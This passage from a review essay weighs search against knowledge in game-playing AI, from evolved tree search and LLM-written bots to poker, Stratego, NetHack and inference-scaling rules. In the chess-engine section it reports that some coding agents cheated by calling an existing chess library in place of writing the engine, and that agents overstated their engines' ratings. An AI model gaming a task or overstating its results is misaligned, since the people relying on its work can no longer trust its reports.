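Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used AlphaEvolve to improve Monte Carlo tree search for many games at once. Their programs combine search code shared by all games with heuristics specific to each game. The search code determines which move to simulate next, how to carry results back up the tree and which move to play. The heuristics suggest promising moves and estimate the value of a position and, in games with hidden information, what the player cannot see. Gemini 3.5 Flash proposed the changes to both parts.

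If the two parts evolved as a single program, good heuristics could make poor search code look strong. The system therefore tests all new heuristics with the same reference search, which uses AlphaZero's formula for choosing moves. It scores new search code by how much it improves on the reference when both use the same heuristics:

amplification = (new result − reference result) / (best possible result − reference result)

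Amplification is the fraction of the possible improvement over the reference search that a new search achieves. If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, and the average result rises from 0.2 with the reference search to 0.4 with the new one, the new search has gained 0.2 of a possible 0.8, so its amplification is 0.25. The same gain from 0.7 would score 0.67, because the possible gain was only 0.3. A second score compares the new search with the heuristics playing alone. Once the programs stop improving against an opponent, the best of them becomes the next opponent.

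Li and colleagues ran this process five times on 50 training games. They compared the resulting search code with 15 established versions of Monte Carlo tree search, giving every program 50 milliseconds per move. The table shows how often the evolved search ranked above the reference search.

| Test games | Number of games | Evolved search ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| Training games | 50 | 65% |
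| Other existing games | 19 | 62% |
| Newly generated games | 360 | 70% |
| Games with trained neural networks | 17 | 53% |

These percentages are shares of games such as Oware or Amazons, not of individual matches, so the Elo formula does not apply. The result for the 360 new games is the most informative, because neither the evolved code nor the language model could have been fitted to them. When neural networks replaced the written heuristics, the margin of error was 8 percentage points, so the evolved search had no clear advantage over AlphaZero's formula.

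Better search code can save a lot of computation. In two simplified forms of poker, the evolved search was harder to exploit with 50 or 100 simulations than the reference search was with 1,000.

The improvements are modest adjustments to known methods. The most consistent of the five runs produced code that explores more when there are many legal moves. It multiplies the exploration constant by 1 + 0.05 × ln(number of moves), which is 1.17 for a position with 30 moves and 1.28 for one with 250. When Li and colleagues removed the main changes one at a time, results with written heuristics sometimes got worse and sometimes got better, so the evidence supports the combination of changes more than any single one.

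### Can search replace missing knowledge?

Li and colleagues also played the evolved programs against specialised engines in ten board and card games. At medium and top difficulty, the engines won nearly every game. Even at entry-level difficulty, the evolved programs achieved meaningful scores only in Othello and had limited success in Go and chess.

| Game | Evolved program's score | Equivalent Elo difference |
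|---|---|---|
| Othello | 32% to 41% | −131 to −63 |
| Go on a 9×9 board | at most 10% | −382 or worse |
| Chess | at most 7% | −449 or worse |

Li and colleagues conclude that search improves on whatever evaluation a program has but cannot compensate for missing knowledge. Their best evidence is that the evolved search with written heuristics beat the same search with small neural networks in nearly all their games. The networks were also weaker than the heuristics when neither used search, so adding search did not make up for the networks' weaker evaluations.

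The losses to the engines are weaker evidence because a specialised engine usually differs from a general program in much more than its evaluation. A chess engine, for example, also has fast move generation and a search designed for chess. A cleaner test would give the evolved search the engine's evaluation, or let it keep its own evaluation and search for a hundred times as long.

The claim that more search cannot make up for missing knowledge is also too strong for games in general, though it holds for chess at practical thinking times. Random simulations nearly matched the transformer MAV in Connect Four, but in chess MAV's knowledge added almost 2,200 Elo points. Even if every doubling of the simulations added 100 points, search would need 22 doublings, or about four million times the computation, to close that gap.

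### Chess engines written by coding agents

In a June 2026 study by Acher and Jézéquel, two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, built 34 chess engines in 17 programming languages, ranging from C and Rust to Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. The researchers gave the agents no chess knowledge or design advice, but the agents already knew the methods used in chess programs. They produced at least one working engine in every language.

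The strongest engines were rated between 1900 and 2100, and all of them were written in mainstream compiled languages, which run fast. Engines in more unusual languages were hundreds to thousands of points weaker. They also took more prompting and money to build, typically 25 to 50 prompts and $60 to $480.

Speed could account for much of the difference in strength. An engine that runs 100 times slower loses 6.6 doublings of speed. That is a loss of about 465 points at 70 points per doubling, or about 1,500 at 225 points per doubling, the average for Stockfish 8 at its lowest node counts. But the study does not isolate the effect of speed, because the agents' familiarity with the language, their budgets and the features they chose also varied. Acher and Jézéquel therefore decline to rank the languages by their effect on strength.

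The agents set up their own rating tests without being asked, and their estimates were about 200 to 1,100 points too high. Acher and Jézéquel blame the overestimates on matches with too few games and too little thinking time. An agent that overrates its engine may keep useless changes and stop too soon.

Playing too few games would normally produce both overestimates and underestimates, so something else must push the estimates upward. One possible cause is selecting the best of several results. In a ten-game match without draws between equal players, luck typically moves the measured difference by about 110 points. If an agent tests 20 equally strong versions this way and reports the best result, it will overestimate that version's strength by about 200 points on average. Larger errors need another explanation, such as the short thinking times.

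A few agents cheated by calling an existing chess library instead of writing the engine. Selecting programs only by their results would reward this, so the loop also needs separate checks on the code. Li and colleagues' system, for instance, rejects heuristics that use an opponent's hidden information.

### Contests with human-written bots

The first large contest, *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, November 2025), was mainly between models. Eight models wrote programs for six games, including poker and a tank battle, and competed in 1,680 tournaments of 15 rounds each. Before each round, a model could read the logs of earlier rounds and take up to 30 steps to edit its code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall rating, ahead of GPT-5 and o3, but it won none of 150 rounds against an expert's bot in RobotRumble, a game in which programs command teams of robots.

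The models made poor use of the logs. In almost 80% of rounds, o3 made edits that neither the logs nor its own tests supported. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes more often than any other model, but only in 56% of rounds. It won 71% of rounds overall, but less than a third of those that followed a loss. Some of that drop is expected, because a model loses more often to strong opponents and then faces the same opponent again.

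Yang and colleagues also had models climb two ladders of human-written programs, starting with the weakest. One had 58 programs for RobotRumble, and the other had 264 for Core War, in which programs try to disable each other inside a simulated computer. No model finished either ladder, but the paper is unclear about how far they got. It calls GPT-5 mini's rank of 57 out of 58 in RobotRumble the best result, which would put it one step from the top. But if rank 1 is the strongest program, 57 is near the bottom, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, at rank 43. The second reading fits much better with the models' results against each other and with the paper's statement that models remain substantially behind human experts.

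Also in November 2025, *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?* (Danassis, 2025) reported a tournament in which programs run competing delivery companies. Each program bids for 50 delivery jobs and then plans routes for its two vehicles, and the more profitable company wins. GPT-5 Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepThink R1 wrote 40 programs in response to five kinds of prompt. The 17 human-written programs predate ChatGPT. Graduate students wrote 12 of them for a course, and laboratory staff wrote the other five as simple baselines.

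| Program | Matches won |
|---|---|
| Best student program | 97% |
| Fifth-best student program | 86% |
| Best model-written program (GPT-5) | 85% |
| Fixed-bid baseline | 69% |
| Median model-written program | about 43% |

Students' programs took the top five places over 38,304 matches. The fixed-bid baseline estimates the average cost of ten random jobs and bids that amount for every job. It still finished above 33 of the 40 model-written programs. When GPT-5 Pro tried to improve the winning student's program, the new version came tenth.

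The students had two to three weeks, alongside their other courses. Their 12 programs were the last eight in a class knockout tournament and four others that did well against the baselines. The models had little chance to learn from play. One type of prompt gave them scores from games against their own program, and another gave them a critique of the code, but most of their other feedback was error messages. The tournament therefore mainly tested programs written without the full cycle of playing and selecting.

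*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) tested much newer models in October 2026. Nine models each had five one-hour sessions to write a bot for *StarCraft: Brood War*, a real-time strategy game. They started with a program that only gathers resources and two human-written libraries for simulating fights and analysing maps. They could practise against the same 13 bots later used to score them. Each finished bot played 18 games against each of those opponents, for a total of 1,170 games per model.

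GPT-6 Astra came first among the models but won only 7% of its games against the three top human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain, a deficit of about 450 Elo points. Conditions were easier than in a normal tournament because every game was played on one of three two-player maps. The best predictor of a model's score was how much it practised against the seven strongest opponents. Claude Fable 5.1 was an exception, as it practised almost entirely against weaker bots but scored about the same as the third-placed model.

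Huang and Xiao's results, from September 2026, are better for the models but do not overturn the results above. Their agents wrote programs for *StarCraft II* and for a version of *Civilization*, and played them against the games' built-in computer opponents. Such opponents are usually far weaker than the best tournament bots. The hardest *StarCraft II* opponent, which has unfair advantages, beat every program by Claude Fable 5 in every test game. Three programs by GPT-6 Astra won 33 of 48 games against it. In *Civilization*, Claude Fable 5's programs won about 5% of their games under the hardest conditions tested, while GPT-6 Astra's won all 48.

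### Comparing an hour with years of work

StarSkirmish measures what a model can build in an hour. Programmers spent years on the strongest opponents, so the results can't be used to judge whether models or people are better at designing bots. The models also had some advantages, since they started with libraries that people had written and could practise against the bots they had to beat.

Effort could be equalised by, for example, hours, money or number of test games, and the winner may depend on which is used. Programming contests come closest to equalising hours. In AtCoder's heuristic contests, competitors write code for an optimisation problem that has no known perfect solution. Danassis notes that an OpenAI system came second to a human in one such contest in July 2025. Sakana AI reports that its ALE-Agent later won another, AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, making its first submission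 two hours after the start.

Longer contests may favour people. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) compared coding agents with past human entries in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 014, using the same scoring program for both. The agents made little progress after the first day, while the ten best people kept improving and overtook them within days. A comparison that gives both sides equal time can therefore favour either one, depending on how long it lasts. Entries in these contests don't play against an opponent's program, so the results are only indirect evidence about games.

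### What a larger budget adds

More work produces better bots, at least at first. McPheeters (2026) writes in *StarSkirmish Bench*, the first version of the contest, that leading models now benefit significantly from working for more than an hour, and he plans longer sessions. In Huang and Xiao's *StarCraft II* experiments, Claude Fable 5's programs for one of the middle difficulty levels won an average of 2 out of 16 games at the start, 8 after three hours, and about 11 by the end.

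In the dungeon game, the strongest models reached 90% of their final score within the first 25% to 40% of a session. By the last third, almost all the levels that new versions of a program gained were ones that earlier versions had cleared and later ones had lost. In one session, GPT-5.6-Sol worked on *Civilization* for about 190 hours and tried some 300 versions of its program, but the program it produced won none of its 16 test games. In two other sessions on the same task, the same model produced programs that won 12 and 16 games.

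Changing opponents may help the loop keep improving. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used language models to evolve programs for Core War, adding a new opponent each round. The programs became more robust with more rounds, according to Sakana AI's summary of the work.

Liu and colleagues compare an agent's progress with a simple alternative, which is to start afresh many times and keep the best attempt. Suppose one side makes *n* independent attempts and the other makes *m*. The best attempt overall is equally likely to be any of the *n* + *m*, so the first side has it with probability *n*/(*n* + *m*). Its odds of winning are *n* to *m*, and its Elo lead is:

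lead = 400 × log₁₀(*n*/*m*)

Ten times as many attempts are therefore worth 400 points. The same rule holds in the random-number game that Christiano compared with Hex.

The researchers tested four coding agents on 14 problems in optimisation, programming and machine learning, with up to 100 million tokens per session. At first, several agents gained more than 400 points from a tenfold increase in tokens, presumably because they could build on their earlier work. All four gained less at the largest budgets, so spending the extra tokens on a new session would have worked better. On a packing puzzle, splitting 100 million tokens among three sessions was 264 points better than one long session and 355 points better than ten short ones.

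The game-playing bots that a model writes also vary enough between sessions to make repeated attempts worthwhile. In the delivery tournament, GPT-5's ten programs won an average of 75.5 matches out of 112, but the best won 95.4. The two that it wrote with the help of a critique won 83.5 and 25. Choosing the best bot is harder than choosing the best solution to a packing puzzle, which a scoring program can identify at once. Comparing bots takes many games, and if the test opponents are too weak or too few, the winner may not be the bot that would do best against new ones.

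## Hidden information, real-time play and long games

A chess program has access to the whole position, can simulate any move exactly, usually has minutes to compute, and rarely plays more than a hundred or so moves in a game. All of this makes search more useful. Poker and Stratego hide part of the position. Real-time games continue while a program is computing. Adventure games such as NetHack last for tens of thousands of turns, and the player can't try out moves on a copy of the game.

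### Why guessing the hidden cards fails

Suppose a poker pot holds $100 and the opponent bets another $100. The program has a hand that beats only a bluff. Calling wins $200 if the opponent is bluffing and loses $100 otherwise.

A search from one guessed position assigns the opponent a particular hand, so calling is always right if that hand is weak and folding is always right if it is strong. Averaging over many guesses doesn't solve the problem. If the program estimates that 40% of these bets are bluffs, a call gains 0.4 × 200 − 0.6 × 100 = $20 on average, so it calls every time. An opponent who notices this will stop bluffing, and every call will then lose $100. If the program always folds instead, the opponent can bluff with every weak hand.

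The program should call half the time, at random. A bluff risks $100 to win the $100 already in the pot, so it breaks even against a player who calls half the time. The opponent should make a third of its bets bluffs, so that calling also breaks even. Neither player can then gain by changing strategy. Searching a single guessed position would not find this answer, because in each such position either calling or folding is better.

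The value of a move in poker also depends on hands that the players could have but don't. Betting with a weak hand is profitable only if the player would often make the same bet with a strong one. A sound search therefore tracks the probability of every hand that either player could have, given the betting so far, and works out a strategy for all of them together. This includes hands the program knows it doesn't have, because the opponent can't rule them out. In Texas hold'em, a player has one of 1,326 possible two-card hands, which is few enough for a computer to handle.

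### What 20 seconds of search was worth in poker

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built the poker program Libratus this way. It calculated a rough strategy for the whole game in advance, then recalculated the later part of each hand in more detail during play. In January 2017 it beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands.

In a 2024 TED AI talk, Brown said that letting a poker program search for 20 seconds improved it as much as making its model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. The model was a large table of strategies, not a neural network, and it treated similar hands as identical to save memory. A larger table can distinguish more hands, but like Jones's Hex networks, it has to cover the whole game, while a search covers only the hand in progress.

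Nobody built a table 100,000 times larger, so Brown's figure must be an extrapolation from smaller ones. But even if it is too high by a factor of 100, a few seconds of search still helped as much as making the table 1,000 times larger.

### Ataraxos in Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a board and learns what an enemy piece is only when two pieces fight. One of the pieces is a flag, and a player wins by capturing the opponent's. More than 10^33 arrangements are possible, so a program can't list them as it can list poker hands. In *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026), the computer scientist Gabriele Farina says that poker techniques "definitely could not scale in this setting".

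Farina's team built a program called Ataraxos, which samples likely arrangements instead of listing them all. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, describe its four parts. One network arranges the pieces at the start. A second proposes moves and estimates the result. A third, the belief network, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces one at a time, taking into account those it has already predicted, so that it doesn't, for example, put the flag in two places. The fourth part is a search, which chooses each move in four steps:

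1. The belief network generates possible arrangements of the hidden pieces.
2. For each candidate move, the program plays the game forward from these arrangements for up to 40 plies, with the move network choosing for both sides.
3. It averages the network's estimates of the final positions to get a value for each candidate.
4. It shifts probability towards the candidates with higher values and picks a move at random from the new probabilities.

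Leaving out a small correction that favours randomness, the last step amounts to:

new probability = constant × network's probability × e^(value/0.02)

If two moves are equally likely at first and their values differ by 0.02, the better one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. The search still uses the network's original probabilities, so it adjusts the network's strategy instead of replacing it.

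The networks learned from 163 million games of self-play. When information is hidden, self-play can cycle between strategies, because more bluffing leads to more calling, which leads to less bluffing, and so on. Ataraxos counters this with a penalty that keeps its play close to random at first. The penalty then gradually weakens, and the learning steps shrink with it. When the researchers weakened the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast but became predictable and stopped learning.

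Training took 16 GPUs for a week, plus four days on four GPUs for the belief network. At 2025 prices, this costs less than $8,000.

### Results against people, with and without search

Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and more Dutch titles than anyone else. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1, scoring 85%, which corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt and had three weeks to look for a weakness. KataGo faced a harder test, because the programs that exposed its errors were trained specifically to beat it. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

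Sokota and colleagues also measured how much the search added. The times are for one high-end GPU, an Nvidia H100.

| Version | Seconds per move | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Move network alone | 0.004 | 2095 |
| Search, 10 plies, 200 simulations | 0.26 | 2169 |
| Search, 40 plies, 1,000 simulations (used against Niemeijer) | 1.26 | 2218 |
| The same, with hidden pieces guessed as if the opponent moved at random | 1.07 | 2148 |
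| The same, ignoring the network's own probabilities | 1.26 | 1733 |

In Stratego, the full search used about 300 times as much computation as the network alone and gained 123 rating points, or about 15 per doubling of computation. In Go, search added more than 2,000 points to AlphaGo Zero's network. The two rating scales differ, and Sokota and colleagues warn that the randomness of good Stratego play compresses rating differences, but search still contributed much less in Stratego. The Stratego search also can't keep improving indefinitely with more time, because it is designed to imitate a single step of training.

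The last row shows how search can do harm. Without the pull towards the network's own probabilities, the program almost always plays whichever move has the highest estimate. Because it simulates the opponent with its own move network, it exploits that network's peculiarities, which real opponents don't share. This version was 362 points weaker than the network without search.

Games against people in Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, provide some evidence of what search adds. The belief network wasn't ready when the matches began, so the move network played without search. It still won all three of its 50-game series against top players, so it didn't need search to play at their level. In one of those series it beat Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21, with 3 draws. With search, it later beat him by 31 to 14, with 5 draws. The improvement is in the expected direction, but with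 only 50 games in each series it could be luck.

### The contrast with DeepNash

DeepNash, DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, also learned by self-play but used essentially no search. In 2022 it won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon, though most strong players had left the site by then, according to Sokota and colleagues. At the 2023 world championship DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9. It lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced, including Niemeijer.

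| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Training examples | 5–10 trillion | about 50 billion |
| Estimated training cost | $3–4.5 million | less than $8,000 |

DeepNash's cost is a rough estimate, based partly on one designer's memory of how long training took, but no plausible error would explain a cost difference of several hundred times. The two programs have never played each other because DeepNash's code no longer runs.

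Search accounts for the smaller part of this progress. Without search, Ataraxos's network was only 123 points weaker than the full program, and it was already far cheaper to train. Most of the savings came from a better learning method and a simulator that could update about ten million board positions per second. People contributed a great deal of knowledge to Ataraxos, mainly about how to train networks rather than how to play Stratego.

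### When the game doesn't wait

In a real-time game, taking time to think is a disadvantage even when computation is free, because the opponent keeps playing. In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow had language models play *StarCraft: Brood War* against each other live, issuing commands through coding agents. Each of 19 combinations of model and reasoning effort played 18 games. The table gives the results for two OpenAI models.

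| Model and effort | Won–lost | Actions per minute | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 18–0 | 12.6 | $10.54 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 16–2 | 17.2 | $15.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 14–4 | 25.7 | $21.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 11–7 | 8.0 | $3.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 13–5 | 10.1 | $5.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 12–6 | 18.1 | $9.23 |

Both models acted about half as often at the highest effort as at the lowest. Sol did slightly worse at the highest effort, and Swerdlow suggests that it lost time thinking. But Astra did best at the highest effort, where it won every game, so more reasoning can be worth the delay. Neither pattern is firmly established. Sol's results differ by only two games. Astra lost four games at low effort and none at extra high, but if effort made no difference, there would still be about a one in ten chance of all four losses falling at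 the same one of these two levels.

The recorded games are better evidence that delay did harm. OpenAI's models often sent a single worker across the map to harass the enemy base, and the opposing model would spend dozens of seconds reasoning about how to respond while the rest of its base stood idle. Older models played as if the game were turn-based, and their opponents destroyed them while they were still reasoning.

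Slow thinking doesn't explain every failure. In one game that lasted 43 minutes, Grok 4.6 issued only six batches of commands and never built a fighting unit. It wrote 11,138 tokens of reasoning, which would take under two minutes at 100 tokens per second. Swerdlow attributes such games to the model's failure to keep observing and acting. No model played above beginner level, and Swerdlow thinks a beginner with one simple early attack would have beaten them all.

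One way to handle real-time play is to pause the game while the model computes, as in a run of the puzzle game Portal by GPT-6 Astra that Notebookcheck describes. Models can also do the computation before the game starts, as in McPheeters' contest, where they wrote bots to play StarCraft.

### A trained network in Generals.io

A network trained in advance can also move quickly. Generals.io is a real-time game in which two players expand their armies over a grid and try to capture each other's base, the general. Players see only their territory and the squares next to it, and both move at once every half second. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026), an agent learned the game from scratch in seven days on four GPUs.

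The agent plays without search. A network with 15 million parameters chooses each move directly from what the player can see and remember, and it is fast enough to run on a laptop without a GPU. Ataraxos's full search would be too slow here even on an H100, because it takes an average of 1.26 seconds per move.

Over two months on the game's public ladder, the agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings. It beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, by 189 games to 67, and shimatetsu, the other top-rated player, by 32 to 18. These scores correspond to leads of about 180 and 100 Elo points, although the second is uncertain because it is based on only 50 games.

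Human.exe, the strongest program written entirely by hand, takes the opposite approach. Each turn it goes through about thirty kinds of plan in a fixed order and plays the first that applies, using route-finding and other optimisation methods to work out the details. It also tracks where hidden armies might be. The agent's learned policy won all 13 rated games against Human.exe, which combines human knowledge with a good deal of computation during play.

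The network learned to track hidden information without a separate belief network. One internal component concentrates on the part of the map where the enemy general is likely to be. After first contact with the enemy but before the general was visible, its peak was on or next to the correct 3×3 block of squares 79% of the time, compared with 12% for a random guess. Straka and colleagues note that they haven't shown that the network uses this component to choose moves.

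Straka and colleagues also tested one kind of human advice directly by adding hand-designed rewards for making progress to the basic reward for winning. The extra rewards gave an average lead of 150 Elo points after 24 hours of training on one GPU, but only 90 after 48 hours. The final agent trained on roughly ten times as much data without the extra rewards. The researchers expect the lead to keep shrinking, but they didn't train a final agent with the extra rewards for comparison.

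### NetHack: one life and tens of thousands of turns

NetHack is a text-based dungeon game in which death is permanent. To win, or "ascend", a player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a randomly generated dungeon and carry it back up and out through several more levels. Looking 40 moves ahead does little to help plan a journey this long, and a single mistake can end it. A player who has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a fatal mistake each turn has about a 2% chance of surviving 37,000 turns. To survive that long half the time, the player would need to cut the risk to about 1 in 53,000 per turn.

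In the NetHack Challenge, a 2021 competition between programs, bots that relied on hand-written knowledge outscored learned ones by a factor of more than four in the median game, according to *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023). No entry came close to winning the game. Language models did little better at first. In BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment*, where a win counts as 100% progress, the best of an older group of models, o1-preview, averaged 1.57%.

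GPT-6 Astra won NetHack in September 2026 on its third attempt, after coming close on its first. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, a post on the blog Vaguely Aligned, believes this is the first recorded win by a language model. The game took 37,140 turns. The model built its own interface to the game, although Kenny had thought in January that success would require a carefully hand-built one. Kenny neither wrote nor read any of the code. The interface organised the screen's contents, sent several actions at once when that was safe, automated tedious tasks and kept notes in files, so that the model didn't have to keep the whole game in one conversation.

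The model played with access to NetHack's source code, which contains the exact rules for every monster and item. Experienced human players often read it too, but the result isn't directly comparable with those of programs that had to learn the rules by playing. The character was a dwarvish Valkyrie, one of the easier choices for a beginner. The model won one of three attempts, which are too few to estimate reliably how often it would win in general.

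Long games are less demanding when failure isn't final, as in Minecraft, where a player who dies returns to the game. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reports that four agents defeated the game's final boss in 27 hours and 14 minutes. They wrote 2,783 programs to control their characters and died 605 times. They spent half the time reaching the boss's dimension and the other half winning the fight. But being able to continue doesn't guarantee recovery. In a 141-hour test described in Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, the model farmed for several hours after an explosion killed its character.

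In *Slay the Spire*, a card game in which one defeat ends the run, leading models win more than 90% of games at the easiest difficulty setting but at most 20% at the hardest, according to *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026).

Learned policies have also improved at long games. In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) trained a 14-million-parameter network on Craftax, a dungeon and survival game built for research. The network started with no knowledge of the game and earned 71% of the maximum possible reward after 20 billion steps of play. That much practice is feasible only because Craftax runs very fast.

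### Search on a copy of NetHack

Antithesis, a software-testing company, searched NetHack as a chess engine searches chess, by running the game on a system that can return to any earlier moment and replay it exactly. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) reports that the search finds a winning path within five minutes for nearly 80% of seeds, the numbers that determine the dungeon and every random event. The median time for the seeds it solves is under two minutes. It can also win with any type of character.

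The search can undo mistakes, which wasn't possible in Astra's game. If a monster kills the character, the program goes back and tries something else, and it can keep whichever line of play had the luckiest dice rolls. The resulting path works only for that seed, so a player couldn't use it as a strategy in a new game. People and AI agents also guided the search with partial descriptions of how to win, and the search filled in the rest. The times are in wall-clock minutes, so they don't show how much computation the search used.

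Even with those qualifications, search was useful despite the game's length. The program could rewind an exact copy of the game, which made up for much of the difficulty, including the hidden map and permanent deaths.

### Whether computation or knowledge mattered more

The last column of the table counts only computation during play, not training.

| Game | Condition missing | What made the larger difference |
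|---|---|---|
| Poker | Known position | Computation: Brown equated 20 seconds of search with a model 100,000 times larger |
| Stratego | Known position | Learned knowledge: search added 123 points to an already strong network |
| Brood War, played live by language models | Known position, time to think | Probably the model's knowledge: Astra at low effort won more games than Sol at any effort |
| Generals.io | Known position, time to think | Learned knowledge: the agent beat the best players without search |
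| NetHack, played normally | Known position, a copy to search, a short game | Knowledge: hand-written rules in 2021, a language model with the source code in 2026 |
| NetHack, on a copy that can be rewound | A short game | Computation, guided by partial plans |

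## What the Elo curves imply outside games

Chess engines have gained strength from extra computation for decades, and people often treat this as evidence about AI in general. In its simplest form, the argument is that more computation has steadily produced better play, so it will also produce better proofs, programs, diagnoses and plans. This inference needs four premises:

1. Someone can cheaply check whether an outcome is good.
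2. A program can simulate the consequences of an action before choosing it.
3. The gains continue over the range of computation that matters.
4. A gain in Elo points corresponds to something of value in the new task.

In chess, the rules decide who has won, and a program can try any move on a copy of the board. The Elo gains from faster search shrink at high speeds, but they lasted long enough to take engines far past the best human players. Outside games, any of these conditions can fail even when the others hold.

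### Two readings of chess history

The AI researcher Richard Sutton made the best-known version of the argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He claimed that general methods that use computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge throughout 70 years of AI research. Researchers build in what they know about a problem, which helps at first. Progress then stalls, and a method based on search or learning overtakes theirs as computation gets cheaper. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

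Of Sutton's examples, only chess and Go involve search during use. In speech and vision, the extra computation went mainly into learning from data, so these examples are evidence that more training compute helps, but little evidence that a finished program improves when given more time to compute. Sutton also counts learned knowledge as a success for computation, and objects only to knowledge that people build in. Even on that point, his account of chess is too simple, since Deep Blue's designers built a great deal of chess knowledge into its chips. He also doesn't say how much each doubling of computation improves performance, which a forecast would need.

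Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, drew a different lesson from chess in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He observed that modern chess algorithms on a ten-year-old computer beat ten-year-old algorithms on a modern one, even though chess programmers put in far less effort than chip makers. He suggested an informal ranking of ways to spend computing power on artificial minds, in which running more of them helps least, making them larger or faster helps more, and designing them better helps most.

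Carlini's later Pentium experiment supported the chess observation over a much longer period. But programmers relied on modern computers to develop modern engines, so chess does not separate the effects of good design and computation as cleanly as Yudkowsky's ranking requires. His view is compatible with Sutton's, because many better algorithms are better ways of using computation.

### Leela's defeat as an argument for search

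In the 2024 essay *AI Search: The Bitter-er Lesson*, McLaughlin, who had worked on Leela Chess Zero, applied the history of chess to language models. Leela's developers had found that larger networks consistently played better than smaller ones from the same positions. In 2020 they trained their largest network, then lost the championship to Stockfish. McLaughlin attributes the defeat to Stockfish's better search. By analogy, language-model developers who focus on larger networks may be missing a bigger gain from letting models think for longer.

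These matches are weak evidence for search alone. Stockfish was using its hand-written evaluation when it first beat Leela that year, but the margin was narrow enough to be luck. Its later wins also relied on learned knowledge, some of it from Leela.

The writer gwern has described a limit on what search can add. In a discussion of why the engine Houdini 3 gained less from each successive doubling of its node budget, another participant suggested that Houdini was approaching perfect play. gwern replied that the gains level off for weak programs too, as they do in Jones's experiments with Hex, because a fixed program keeps searching within "its own blind spots & errors". A better model would identify the bad lines and search elsewhere.

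The attacks on KataGo fit this explanation well, because even very large searches did not reliably stop them. Alsakka's small chess network fits it less well, because its rating was still climbing steadily in the longest searches tested. The gains may eventually level off, but how much search that takes depends on the model and the task. gwern does not dismiss search, because its results can train a better model, which can then search more usefully, as in AlphaZero.

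### Ord's exchange rate

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, offered a rule of thumb for language models in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). It measures computation in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective gain = gain in training compute + 0.7 × gain in inference compute

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 arithmetic operations and then gives it 10,000 times the usual inference compute. The extra inference compute is equivalent to 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute, so the model should perform about as well as one trained with 10^26.8 operations. Laws that regulate only models above a certain amount of training compute would not take this gain into account.

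The factor of 0.7 lies within a range of 0.5 to 1 that Ord took from two earlier analyses, including Jones's study of Hex, so the rule already assumes some transfer from games. Ord warns against relying on the rule too much, because extra inference helps some tasks far more than others. It helps most when a solution can be checked objectively, as in some mathematics and programming, and it can also help with tasks that have many steps. He suggests looking for tasks that take people a long time and methodical reasoning to solve.

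Ord also expected many techniques to reach plateaus that more inference could not overcome. For a model at the level of GPT-4, 100,000 times the compute might not be useful. But he noted that developers were quickly extending the range over which more compute helped. On a set of visual puzzles, OpenAI's o3 had used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model, with no sign of a plateau.

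### Why Elo points do not convert into task scores

An Elo rating measures results against opponents. If every engine became twice as fast, they would all play better chess, but their average score against each other would still be 50%. A mathematical proof, by contrast, is valid or invalid regardless of who else attempted it. An engine can also gain hundreds of points by making slightly fewer mistakes than its rivals, even if it still makes many, whereas one mistake can invalidate a proof.

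Games also magnify small advantages. If a game has 41 rounds and whoever wins more rounds wins the game, a player who wins each round with 55% probability will win the game about 74% of the time. That advantage is worth 35 Elo points if we rate the players on single rounds, and about 180 if we rate them on whole games. Chess is not a series of independent rounds, but a slightly better player still has many chances to gain an advantage, whereas a program that answers one medical question has only one chance.

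Long tasks outside games can magnify small improvements as well. If a task has 40 steps and every step must succeed, a program that is 98% reliable at each step finishes the task 45% of the time, and one that is 99% reliable finishes it 67% of the time. An Elo curve could therefore make the benefit of computation outside games look either too large or too small.

A task score also has a ceiling of 100%. Suppose each doubling of computation adds the equivalent of 70 Elo points, which multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5:

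| Success rate before doubling | After doubling | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 10 |
| 80% | 86% | 6 |
| 95% | 96.6% | 1.6 |
| 99% | 99.3% | 0.3 |

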